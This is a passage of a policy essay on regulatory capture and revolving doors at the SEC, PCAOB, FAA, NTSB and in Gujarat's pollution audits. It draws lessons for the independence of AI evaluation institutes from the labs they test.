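The one-year rule applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used this threshold to measure how much officials care about future jobs. In 33 federal agencies, an unusually large number of people earned just below it. The researchers estimate that 49% of regulators in such agencies respond to the incentive to stay below the threshold, and that they give up 7.4% of their potential pay. In a draft three months earlier, the researchers had put these figures at 31% and 15%, so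 the exact numbers are not very reliable. But the response itself looks real, because SEC staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the agency's exemption from the rule ended in 2013.

The change at the SEC also provides some of the best evidence that a cooling-off period can reduce leniency. SEC attorneys above the threshold increased their enforcement activity once the rule applied. This finding and that of deHaan and colleagues could both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pushed cases that the SEC had already filed. A lawyer who wants a private job might bring fewer cases but fight each one hard.

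Longer bans might not add much. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, extending the restriction to two years would cut leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the rule by keeping their pay below the threshold, so a ban that covered everyone might reduce both leniency and recruitment more. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which restrictions had little effect on public utility commissioners and state legislators but a significant effect on congressional staff.

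Most of the recent evidence on recruitment is about politicians. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, compared US states that adopted revolving-door laws at different times. They report in a summary for the Cato Institute that the laws reduced the number of new candidates per state legislative district by 0.12, from an average of 0.91, and deterred moderates more than others. The effect on candidates' educational credentials was mixed. Gamalerio and Trombetta (2025), in *Jumping Without Parachutes. Revolving Doors and Political Incentives*, are more optimistic because they find that restrictions matter most to less qualified people.

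An AI testing institute shouldn't count on that. Its best candidates can probably get jobs at labs on technical merit, so a rule against lobbying former colleagues would limit their careers little, but a rule against joining a lab would limit them a lot. Sheila Bair, who ran the US agency that insures bank deposits during the financial crisis, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they regulated, PBS reported. Such a ban would be especially harsh in AI, where few companies do frontier work. Agencies already have trouble keeping people. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of bank regulators who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, against 64% of those who started two decades later, and that better-educated regulators left sooner. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues against applying one rule to every agency.

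Limiting which cases recruits from industry can handle should put off fewer applicants than limiting where they can work next. The SEC seems to do this informally for about a year. New reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned a company that their old firm had audited, but by the second year the chance was 25%. Since the bias lasts for several years, one year looks too short. However, a small institute that recruits mainly from two or three labs may have nobody else to give the work to.

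### Deference without a job offer

Rules about staff moving between regulators and firms would probably not have fixed the problems that David Beim described at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises large banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president asked Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to investigate what had gone wrong. According to Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim reported that managers insisted on consensus and that layers of review weakened findings. He also reported that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that a number of people thought supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks".

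One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) recounts that senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark from the report and he refused. Three weeks is early to be planning a next job, so the remark suggests that the office's habits caused the capture.

Examiners also told Beim that it was demoralising when a bank complained about them and senior management didn't back them up, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). An examiner who gets no support the first time may not raise the next problem, so deference can spread without anyone offering a job. This is close to Kwak's idea of cultural capture, although examiners' fear of their own managers played a large part.

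Beim's report doesn't prove capture. He interviewed people after a disaster, when people were looking for failures, and had no comparison group. Some interviewees blamed the deference on a lack of seniority and training, and some examiners may have wanted bank jobs after all.

### Where an AI evaluator's job falls

The officials most exposed to the revolving door are those with discretion over decisions about a single firm that might later hire them. Patent examiners are the clearest example. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that regulators responded most strongly to outside jobs when their agencies had broad powers, little supervision by elected officials and frequent contact with high-paying industries.

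An AI evaluator's job looks more like a patent examiner's than an SEC trial lawyer's. Each evaluation is usually about one company's model, and there are so few frontier labs that any of them could be the evaluator's next employer. Evaluators also make decisions that outsiders can't easily check, such as how long to keep trying to make a model misbehave or how alarming the summary should sound. The pay gap with industry is probably much wider than at the patent office. But evaluators often work in teams, and some publish their results, both of which make it harder to quietly favour a company.

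Career ambition could still make an evaluator tougher in some respects. Finding a clever way around a model's safeguards shows a skill that labs want to hire, while recommending that a release be delayed mostly just costs the lab money. If evaluators respond to these incentives, they will be keen to find technical flaws but reluctant to say that a model shouldn't be released. Counting the flaws they found would then overstate how tough their institute is.

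Equity in a lab creates a conflict of interest even for someone who never plans to work in industry again. An evaluator who used to work at a lab may still own shares worth many years of a public salary, and a bad finding could reduce their value. A cooling-off period that begins when the evaluator leaves does not remove this conflict. The evaluator would have to sell the shares or stay out of decisions about that lab, and probably about its closest rivals, since bad news for a rival could make the shares more valuable.

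## The US audit regulator set up after Enron

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. Some proposals for overseeing AI auditors would create a similar body. Congress set up the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting frauds led to the collapse of Enron, WorldCom and their auditor, Arthur Andersen. The SEC's *Audit Regulators and Cliff Hangers* recounts this history.

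The audit profession largely policed itself until the new board took over. The board did not change who pays for audits, and companies still pay the firms that check their accounts. Nathan Lundstrom, a former auditor, says in the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) that "you have to keep your client happy" while looking for what the client did wrong.

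### How Congress designed the board

The SEC appoints the board's five members. Under the U.S. Code, exactly two of them must be, or have been, certified public accountants, and an accountant can chair the board only after at least five years out of practice. Members work full time and can't take money from an audit firm, apart from a fixed pension. The board is legally a nonprofit corporation and may pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector.

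The regulator gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies. Under the U.S. Code, each company pays in proportion to its market value. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees. Fines go towards scholarships for accounting students, so the regulator can't increase its budget by fining more. Congress doesn't vote on the budget each year, but the SEC has to approve both the budget and the levy.

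The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their conclusions. The firm can dispute the draft report and then ask the SEC to review the final version. The board publishes its findings, but under the U.S. Code (2019) any criticism of a firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

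### Why the inspectors came from the firms

The limit on accountants applies to the five board members, not their staff. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, searched LinkedIn in November 2019 and found more than 340 board employees who had worked for one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). That was over 40% of the staff, according to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*. More than 160 people had moved from the board to a Big Four firm.

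The simplest explanation for the board's hiring from the big audit firms is that hardly anyone else knew how to audit a very large company. Martin Baumann, who became the board's chief auditor after 33 years at PwC, asked in POGO's *Captured*, "Who else would you hire but people who were trained in accounting". His predecessor came from KPMG and returned there, and his successor came from Deloitte.

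James Doty, a former chair, wanted to abolish the two accountants' seats because they put the profession "one vote away from domination". He said board members could get accounting expertise from the staff. But so many of the staff came from the same firms that abolishing the seats might have changed less than he hoped.

The board's conflict rules were also weak. POGO found that one of the people investigating a whistleblower's complaint about PwC had worked at the firm for ten years. The ethics code apparently allowed this because it restricts work on matters involving a former employer for only 12 months. The leniency that Kubic and colleagues found among SEC reviewers lasted much longer than 12 months.

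### The KPMG leak

KPMG was doing badly in inspections. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. In 2015 the firm hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect it. Sweet had earned about $240,000 at the board, and KPMG paid him $525,000. The SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021), a settlement with Sweet's supervisor at KPMG, gives the fullest account of what followed. Witnesses at a 2019 trial provided more details.

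Before leaving the board, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year. KPMG partners began asking about the board's plans on Sweet's first day at the firm. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran KPMG's national office, reminded Sweet the next day where the paycheck came from. Middendorf denied applying pressure. Sweet handed over the list within days. KPMG could no longer change nearly all the files for the listed audits because it had already locked them, so it used what Sweet knew to prepare its staff for the inspectors' questions.

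Cynthia Holder, an inspector who hoped to follow Sweet to KPMG, was then working on an inspection of the firm. According to POGO, Sweet testified that Holder phoned him to ask whether to write up a possible problem with an audit, and that she agreed when he advised against it. Holder joined KPMG later that year.

In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board, read Holder the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits it was about to inspect, according to the SEC. KPMG had already issued those audit reports, but it had 45 days to finish assembling the files. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested revisions, while a partner told the audit teams that the review was routine monitoring. The inspection results improved so much that the board picked out two of the audits as examples to learn from.

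After the leak came out, the board inspected ten other bank audits as replacements. Six were deficient in how they had checked the banks' allowances for bad loans, an area where the original inspections had produced no criticism. The two groups weren't random samples, but the contrast suggests much of the improvement came from the advance warning. An AI lab that knew which tests an evaluator planned to run could prepare for them in the same way.

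In early 2017 Wada, who had been passed over for promotion, sent Holder a CV and then the full list of audits to be inspected that year, which he called "the grocery list". These audits weren't finished, so most of the harm KPMG could have done with the list hadn't happened yet. But Sweet told one KPMG partner that her audit was on the list, and the partner reported it to her supervisor. KPMG then told the board, so the scheme ended because someone at the firm objected.

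KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and admitted the facts, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The SEC later barred Whittle from practising before it as an accountant. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud, and the judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Sweet, Whittle, Holder and another partner pleaded guilty.

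None of those convictions stands today. In 2022 an appeals court held in another case that a regulator's confidential plans weren't "property" under the fraud law. Prosecutors conceded that this ruling undid the convictions of Middendorf and Wada, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Courts threw out the others too, but Holder had already served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). People who leak an AI institute's secret tests might be just as hard to prosecute for wire fraud.

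The trial also revealed a legal form of access to the board. One of the board's two accountant members, sometimes joined by the other, had been meeting KPMG's leaders privately before the full board questioned them. He had offered such meetings to every firm. Middendorf said the members gave KPMG draft agendas, which the firm used to rehearse.

The leak is weaker evidence of capture than Holder's phone call and Sweet's testimony that another inspector sent KPMG a CV and then went easy on the firm. In those two cases, if Sweet's account is right, the hope of a job changed what an inspector did. The leak did include the deliberate action by industry that Carpenter and Moss require, but KPMG mostly cheated the board rather than changing what the board wanted.

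### Whether inspections improved audits

Despite all this, the inspections seem to have done some good. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in 2020 that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more. Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, which let Phillip Lamoreaux compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the US. He found in 2016 that auditors the board could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, and warned more often that a client might fail, than auditors it could not inspect.

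Inspections work less well when auditors can predict them. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, studied the inspections that large firms run on their own audits. These inspections were often predictable, and audit teams concentrated their effort on the audits that the firm later inspected. Financial reporting improved somewhat in the year of the inspection.

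Firms with worse inspection reports hired more of the board's former staff. Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera (2022), in *The revolving door between large audit firms and the PCAOB*, traced 104 people who had moved from inspection work at the board to senior jobs at the 11 largest firms. Firms that hired more of them had fewer deficiencies, but only after the year in which the recruits arrived. If the recruits had mainly brought secrets, the improvement should have come sooner. Whittle told Sweet that he was most valuable on his first day, since what he knew about the board would go out of date. The delay suggests that most of the others helped their firms to audit better, although firms with bad results might have improved anyway.

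The board was much weaker at punishing what it found. In its first 16 years it cited 808 seriously defective audits by the Big Four but brought only 18 enforcement cases against the firms or their employees, according to POGO (2021). It fined the firms $6.5 million in total, when POGO thinks it could have fined them at least $1.6 billion. POGO's figure works out at about $2 million for every defective audit, and no regulator fines every fault, so the comparison exaggerates the board's leniency, but 18 cases is still very few. Even without a fine, published findings put some pressure on firms by exposing them to lawsuits, as Lundstrom found.

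Fines on individuals were small too. In 2022 the board fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved in the leak. That was a record for an individual in a settled case, according to the PCAOB (2022).

Enforcement became tougher under Erica Williams, who chaired the board until July 2025. The board imposed about $17.6 million in penalties in 2025, roughly half the previous year's total, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Even the reduced figure, which covers firms of all sizes, is well over twice what the Big Four had paid in 16 years. The staff still came largely from the profession, but that evidently doesn't prevent a regulator from becoming stricter when its leaders want it to.

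### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required a substantial reduction in staff. George Kramer, a lawyer at the board for 12 years, describes the SEC's changes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

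SEC chair Paul Atkins had pushed Williams out in July 2025, according to *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY and retired in 2019, well outside the five-year limit. The other new members are Mark Calabria from the White House budget office, Kyle Hauptman, who chaired the federal credit union regulator, and Steven Laughton, who had been counsel to a previous board member. George Botic, a former head of inspections, stayed on.

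In June 2026 the board proposed dropping several quality control rules from 2024, including one that required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its budget for 2027 is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

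The Big Four's inspection results meanwhile improved sharply. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Kramer calculates that the overall rate for 2025 would have been 14 to 17% if the earlier trend had continued, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

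The firms may really have improved, since their results were already getting better before the new members arrived. The board's staff could also have chosen easier audits to inspect. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings from the draft reports. The final reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, which would fit a dispute over some of them. Kramer admits that this is speculation.

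The board's inspection reports on EY are especially awkward because its chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at the firm. Neither the board nor the SEC has announced whether the three stepped aside from decisions about EY. The law keeps draft reports and firms' objections confidential, so outsiders can't compare what the inspectors wrote with what the board published.

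### Capture or political control

The upheaval of 2025 and 2026 looks mainly like political control. The SEC removed the chair, chose the new members and cut the budget, using powers Congress had given it. There is no public evidence that the audit firms asked for any of this, though they have plenty to gain. The SEC had already replaced Doty and the rest of the board in January 2018, and new administrations often change the members, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

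Capture may still have followed. A firm that disputes a finding has better odds if the people deciding are sympathetic, and in July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding advised that "there has never been a better time" to challenge one. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the firms now probably gain more influence for each unit of effort. Congress could ask for the board's drafts. If they showed that the board had dropped sound findings after firms objected, that would be strong evidence of capture. The board could also have different staff inspect another sample of 2025 audits, much as it did after the KPMG leak, and see whether the rate stays near 8%.

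The earlier period is harder to judge. The low fines, the presence of people from the profession and the reluctance to rewrite the profession's rules all fit cultural capture, but caution or a lack of political support could also explain them. Congress had made the board financially independent of the firms and of the annual congressional budget process, but the board had much less protection from the SEC, whose chief accountants have usually come from the Big Four.

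## Two US aviation safety bodies with different designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether new aircraft are safe enough to fly in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. Both depend on engineers who work for the manufacturers, since few other people understand a modern airliner in detail. The FAA lets some of these engineers make decisions on its behalf, while the NTSB lets them help gather evidence and then draws its own conclusions.

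### How manufacturers certify their own aircraft

A manufacturer has to show the FAA that a new design meets the safety rules. The law allows the FAA to delegate much of the checking to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

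The FAA used to appoint these people, called designees, one by one, and each dealt directly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it introduced a system that lets an experienced company choose and manage its own team. Boeing's team had about 1,500 members. Their job was to decide as the FAA would, but Boeing paid and supervised them. Their contact with the FAA's specialists also went through Boeing managers, partly to spare the agency from too many enquiries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

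The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, and two technical staff covered each Boeing model. The FAA meant to delegate routine work to Boeing and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, Boeing's update of a 1960s design. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

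### The flight-control software on the 737 MAX

The MAX's larger engines and their placement made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

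In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four designees eventually learned of the test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed with this approach. Boeing later told the committee that the employees had only decided to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes show that the name was for internal use only.

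In 2015 a designee asked whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 a designee asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments after the second question but decided that the software violated no real requirement. Neither concern reached the FAA.

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours of approving that change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign, because FAA test pilots in another office who knew about it didn't tell them. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request about the manual.

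A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, both after false sensor readings triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA didn't require designees to pass on such concerns, so some of their silence broke no rule. Fear may also have kept some of them quiet. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the designees who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a survey of the FAA's own safety staff that ended in 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, so the results may over-represent unhappy employees.

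In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing its staff objected to the agency's plans for oversight. They argued that it went against human nature to expect a company with so much money at stake to always judge its own aircraft correctly. They also predicted that audits after certification would rarely find an unsafe feature.

### Whether Boeing captured the FAA

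The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the FAA's poor oversight to "regulatory capture". Democratic staff wrote that report, but the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was also critical. It found in 2020 that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and the original assumption about that reaction time had been wrong.

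The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained, finding in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the system didn't make designees independent enough. Some FAA staff told the inspector general that managers had seemed to agree with them in internal meetings and then sided with Boeing after talking to the company, according to NPR's *Watchdog Faults FAA For ‘Significant Misunderstanding’ Of Flight System* (2021).

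In much of the MCAS case, as in the KPMG leak, a company hid things from its overseer rather than capturing it. Managers' decisions to overrule their own specialists are better evidence of capture, as is the growth of delegation. In 2012 an FAA manager, Ali Bahrami, and a Boeing employee who worked on its delegation programme led a committee on reforming certification, and the FAA responded to its recommendations partly by expanding delegation. Bahrami then spent about four years at the manufacturers' trade association before returning to run aviation safety at the FAA.

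Boeing therefore helped to shape a policy that benefited it, which is part of what Carpenter and Moss ask critics to prove. But Congress had ordered the FAA to work with industry on certification, so elected politicians are partly responsible. We also cannot tell from Bahrami's career whether it changed any of his decisions.

### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation argue that no regulator can match a manufacturer's staff. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Other countries' aviation authorities also delegate. American flying had also become very safe while delegation grew, with only one passenger death on US airlines from 2010 to 2018.

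That safety record excludes both MAX crashes, because neither airline was American, and it can't separate the effect of delegation from that of better training or equipment. The argument about expertise is still sound, and the MAX case supports it. Boeing's designees spotted two of the software's most dangerous features before the FAA approved it. But they raised them with colleagues who wanted the aircraft finished, and the FAA never learned of them.

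The FAA could keep using the company's engineers but change whom they answer to, which would cost far less than hiring 10,000 people. It could also do the work itself on the few systems that are new or critical. Neither change guarantees success. The House committee thought FAA specialists would probably have seen the danger if they had known the details of MCAS, but nobody can be sure, and some FAA staff knew about the redesign without raising an alarm.

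### The 2020 reforms and Boeing's recovered authority

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed many of these failures. The FAA must now approve individual designees, who can speak to it directly. It can also penalise managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical systems. The FAA can't delegate approval of a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

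The Act left designees on the manufacturer's payroll. The Senate Commerce Committee reported in 2021 that the FAA was still investigating undue pressure at Boeing. In 2024 an expert panel required by the Act delivered its findings, which the FAA published as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel credited Boeing with reducing opportunities for interference by reorganising the management of designees, The Air Current reported. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one on how to handle new technology in updates of older models.

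Boeing has meanwhile regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates, the final sign-off on each finished aircraft. The FAA had withdrawn that authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Boeing regained full responsibility on 20 July 2026, after eight months of data in which the two had made comparable findings, according to the FAA (2026).

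Alternating weeks are a sensible way to compare two inspectors, and better than taking Boeing's word. However, the announcement gave no figures, and Boeing had a good reason to be strict because it knew the FAA was comparing them. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how Boeing will behave now that the comparison is over. The FAA argues that its inspectors can do more good earlier in production, when they can catch defects before the aircraft is finished. That is plausible, but it depends on how well they use the time. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, describes a later inspector general audit that found weaknesses in this kind of production oversight.

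Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA has also raised its limit on MAX production from 38 to 47 aircraft a month. The FAA imposed the limit after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024.

The FAA seems to have been more cautious about design, which is where MCAS went wrong. It renewed Boeing's delegation for three years in May 2025, but it took almost a decade to approve the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft. In a separate statement, the FAA (2026) said it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments before approving the MAX-7 in August 2026.

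### Why Congress separated the NTSB

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the transport department, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in 1974, reasoning that a crash investigator often has to criticise the agencies that regulate transport and can't do that properly while belonging to one of them. The FAA approves aircraft, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control, so its mistakes are often among the possible causes of a crash.

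The board can't write rules, fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Its main power is to publish what it finds and recommend changes. The transport secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department, and must give reasons for rejecting any part of it. The replies are public. The FAA can still refuse a recommendation, but if it ignores a warning, people will find the record after the next crash. Manufacturers don't have the same legal duty to reply.

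The board has repeatedly criticised Boeing and the FAA together. After a battery caught fire on a 787 in 2013, it blamed Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to notice the flaw during certification. In September 2019 it questioned the assumptions about how pilots would react that were used to approve the MAX. In 2025 it blamed the Alaska Airlines accident mainly on Boeing's poor training and supervision of its factory workers, but also faulted the FAA's oversight.

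### How the party system works

The NTSB has only a few hundred staff, so it needs outside expertise almost as much as the FAA does. It invites organisations whose people or products were involved in an accident to become parties to the investigation. These usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by right. The parties can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

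Engineers from the parties join groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, that examine the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records. Each group writes up the facts it has established. The NTSB's own staff then analyse them without the parties, and the board members vote on the probable cause. A party can submit its own view of the cause, and the NTSB publishes it.

One advantage of this system is that a Boeing engineer works alongside people from the pilots' union, the airline and the FAA, who have different interests and may notice if something is missing. Boeing's designees on the MAX did not work alongside such people. Evaluators who work inside AI labs could be in the same position as the designees if the lab also pays and manages them.

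The main criticism is that manufacturers and airlines expect to be sued over the same accident they are helping to investigate. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, raised this problem in a review the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, and recommended that the board use independent experts more. Keeping companies out of the analysis doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company can still influence which tests investigators run and which documents they know to ask for, and victims' families have no engineers taking part in the investigation.

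The investigation of USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, shows both the danger and the protection against it. Boeing suggested that a pilot might have pressed the wrong rudder pedal. After more than four years, the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilot's command. The board can also punish a party. In 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines accident investigation after the company gave reporters unpublished details about the accident.

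The NTSB's record is clearly better than the FAA's, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. NTSB investigators start with a crash, so they know something went wrong, whereas the FAA has to find the fault in advance. Boeing also doesn't need the NTSB's approval, so it has less to gain from influencing the agency. A certifier that copied the NTSB's party system would still face more pressure than the NTSB does.

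### The president's power over the board

The NTSB has five seats. The president nominates the members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. By law, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat who had been the board's vice chairman, in May 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). A judge later upheld Brown's dismissal and rejected his claim of racial discrimination (Moore, 2026, *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*). Michael Graham, who succeeded Brown as vice chairman, was also retiring, which would leave the board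 with three members unless someone new arrived by 2 October (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*).

Brown's dismissal was an act of political control, and the board's separation from the FAA did not protect the board from it. There is no sign so far that the dismissal made the board more lenient, since its findings against the FAA over the Alaska Airlines accident came the following month. But the remaining members now know they could lose their jobs for criticising an agency whose head the same president appointed.

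## An experiment that changed who paid pollution auditors in Gujarat

The FAA and the NTSB do such different jobs that comparing them can't show how much their designs mattered. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of design more directly in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors at some factories, and left the old system in place at others.

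### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, seemed to be failing. Every plant that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit. For each audit, plants in the study had to hire a private firm to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the plant and the Board.

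Under the rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

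The board trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them, but lost the case.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

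- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
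- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

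### How false reporting worked

The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Suppose a chimney emits 220. If the auditor reports 220, the factory may hire someone else next year. If the auditor invents a reading of 140 instead, the factory appears to comply and the auditor saves the cost of measuring. A reading of 140 also attracts less attention than an unusually low one, such as 30.

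The new system made that 140 riskier. If a college team came back and measured 220, the gap counted against the auditor's accuracy score. For each pollutant, the score used

Δ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. If *s* were 100, this auditor's Δ would be −0.8. The researchers averaged these gaps to decide which pay group an auditor fell into.

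Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit. According to the back-checks, only 41% did. The false reports clustered just below the limit:

| Share of particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks found no such cluster just under the limit. They should have found one if factories had cut pollution just enough to comply, or if industry had captured the regulator and obtained a limit it could only just meet. Auditors even reported readings just under the limit for some plants that were much cleaner, probably because making up a reading was cheaper than taking one.

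Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but some continued, as the 39% in the table shows.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new system. The new system therefore didn't get its results by attracting more honest firms.

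### Whether the factories polluted less

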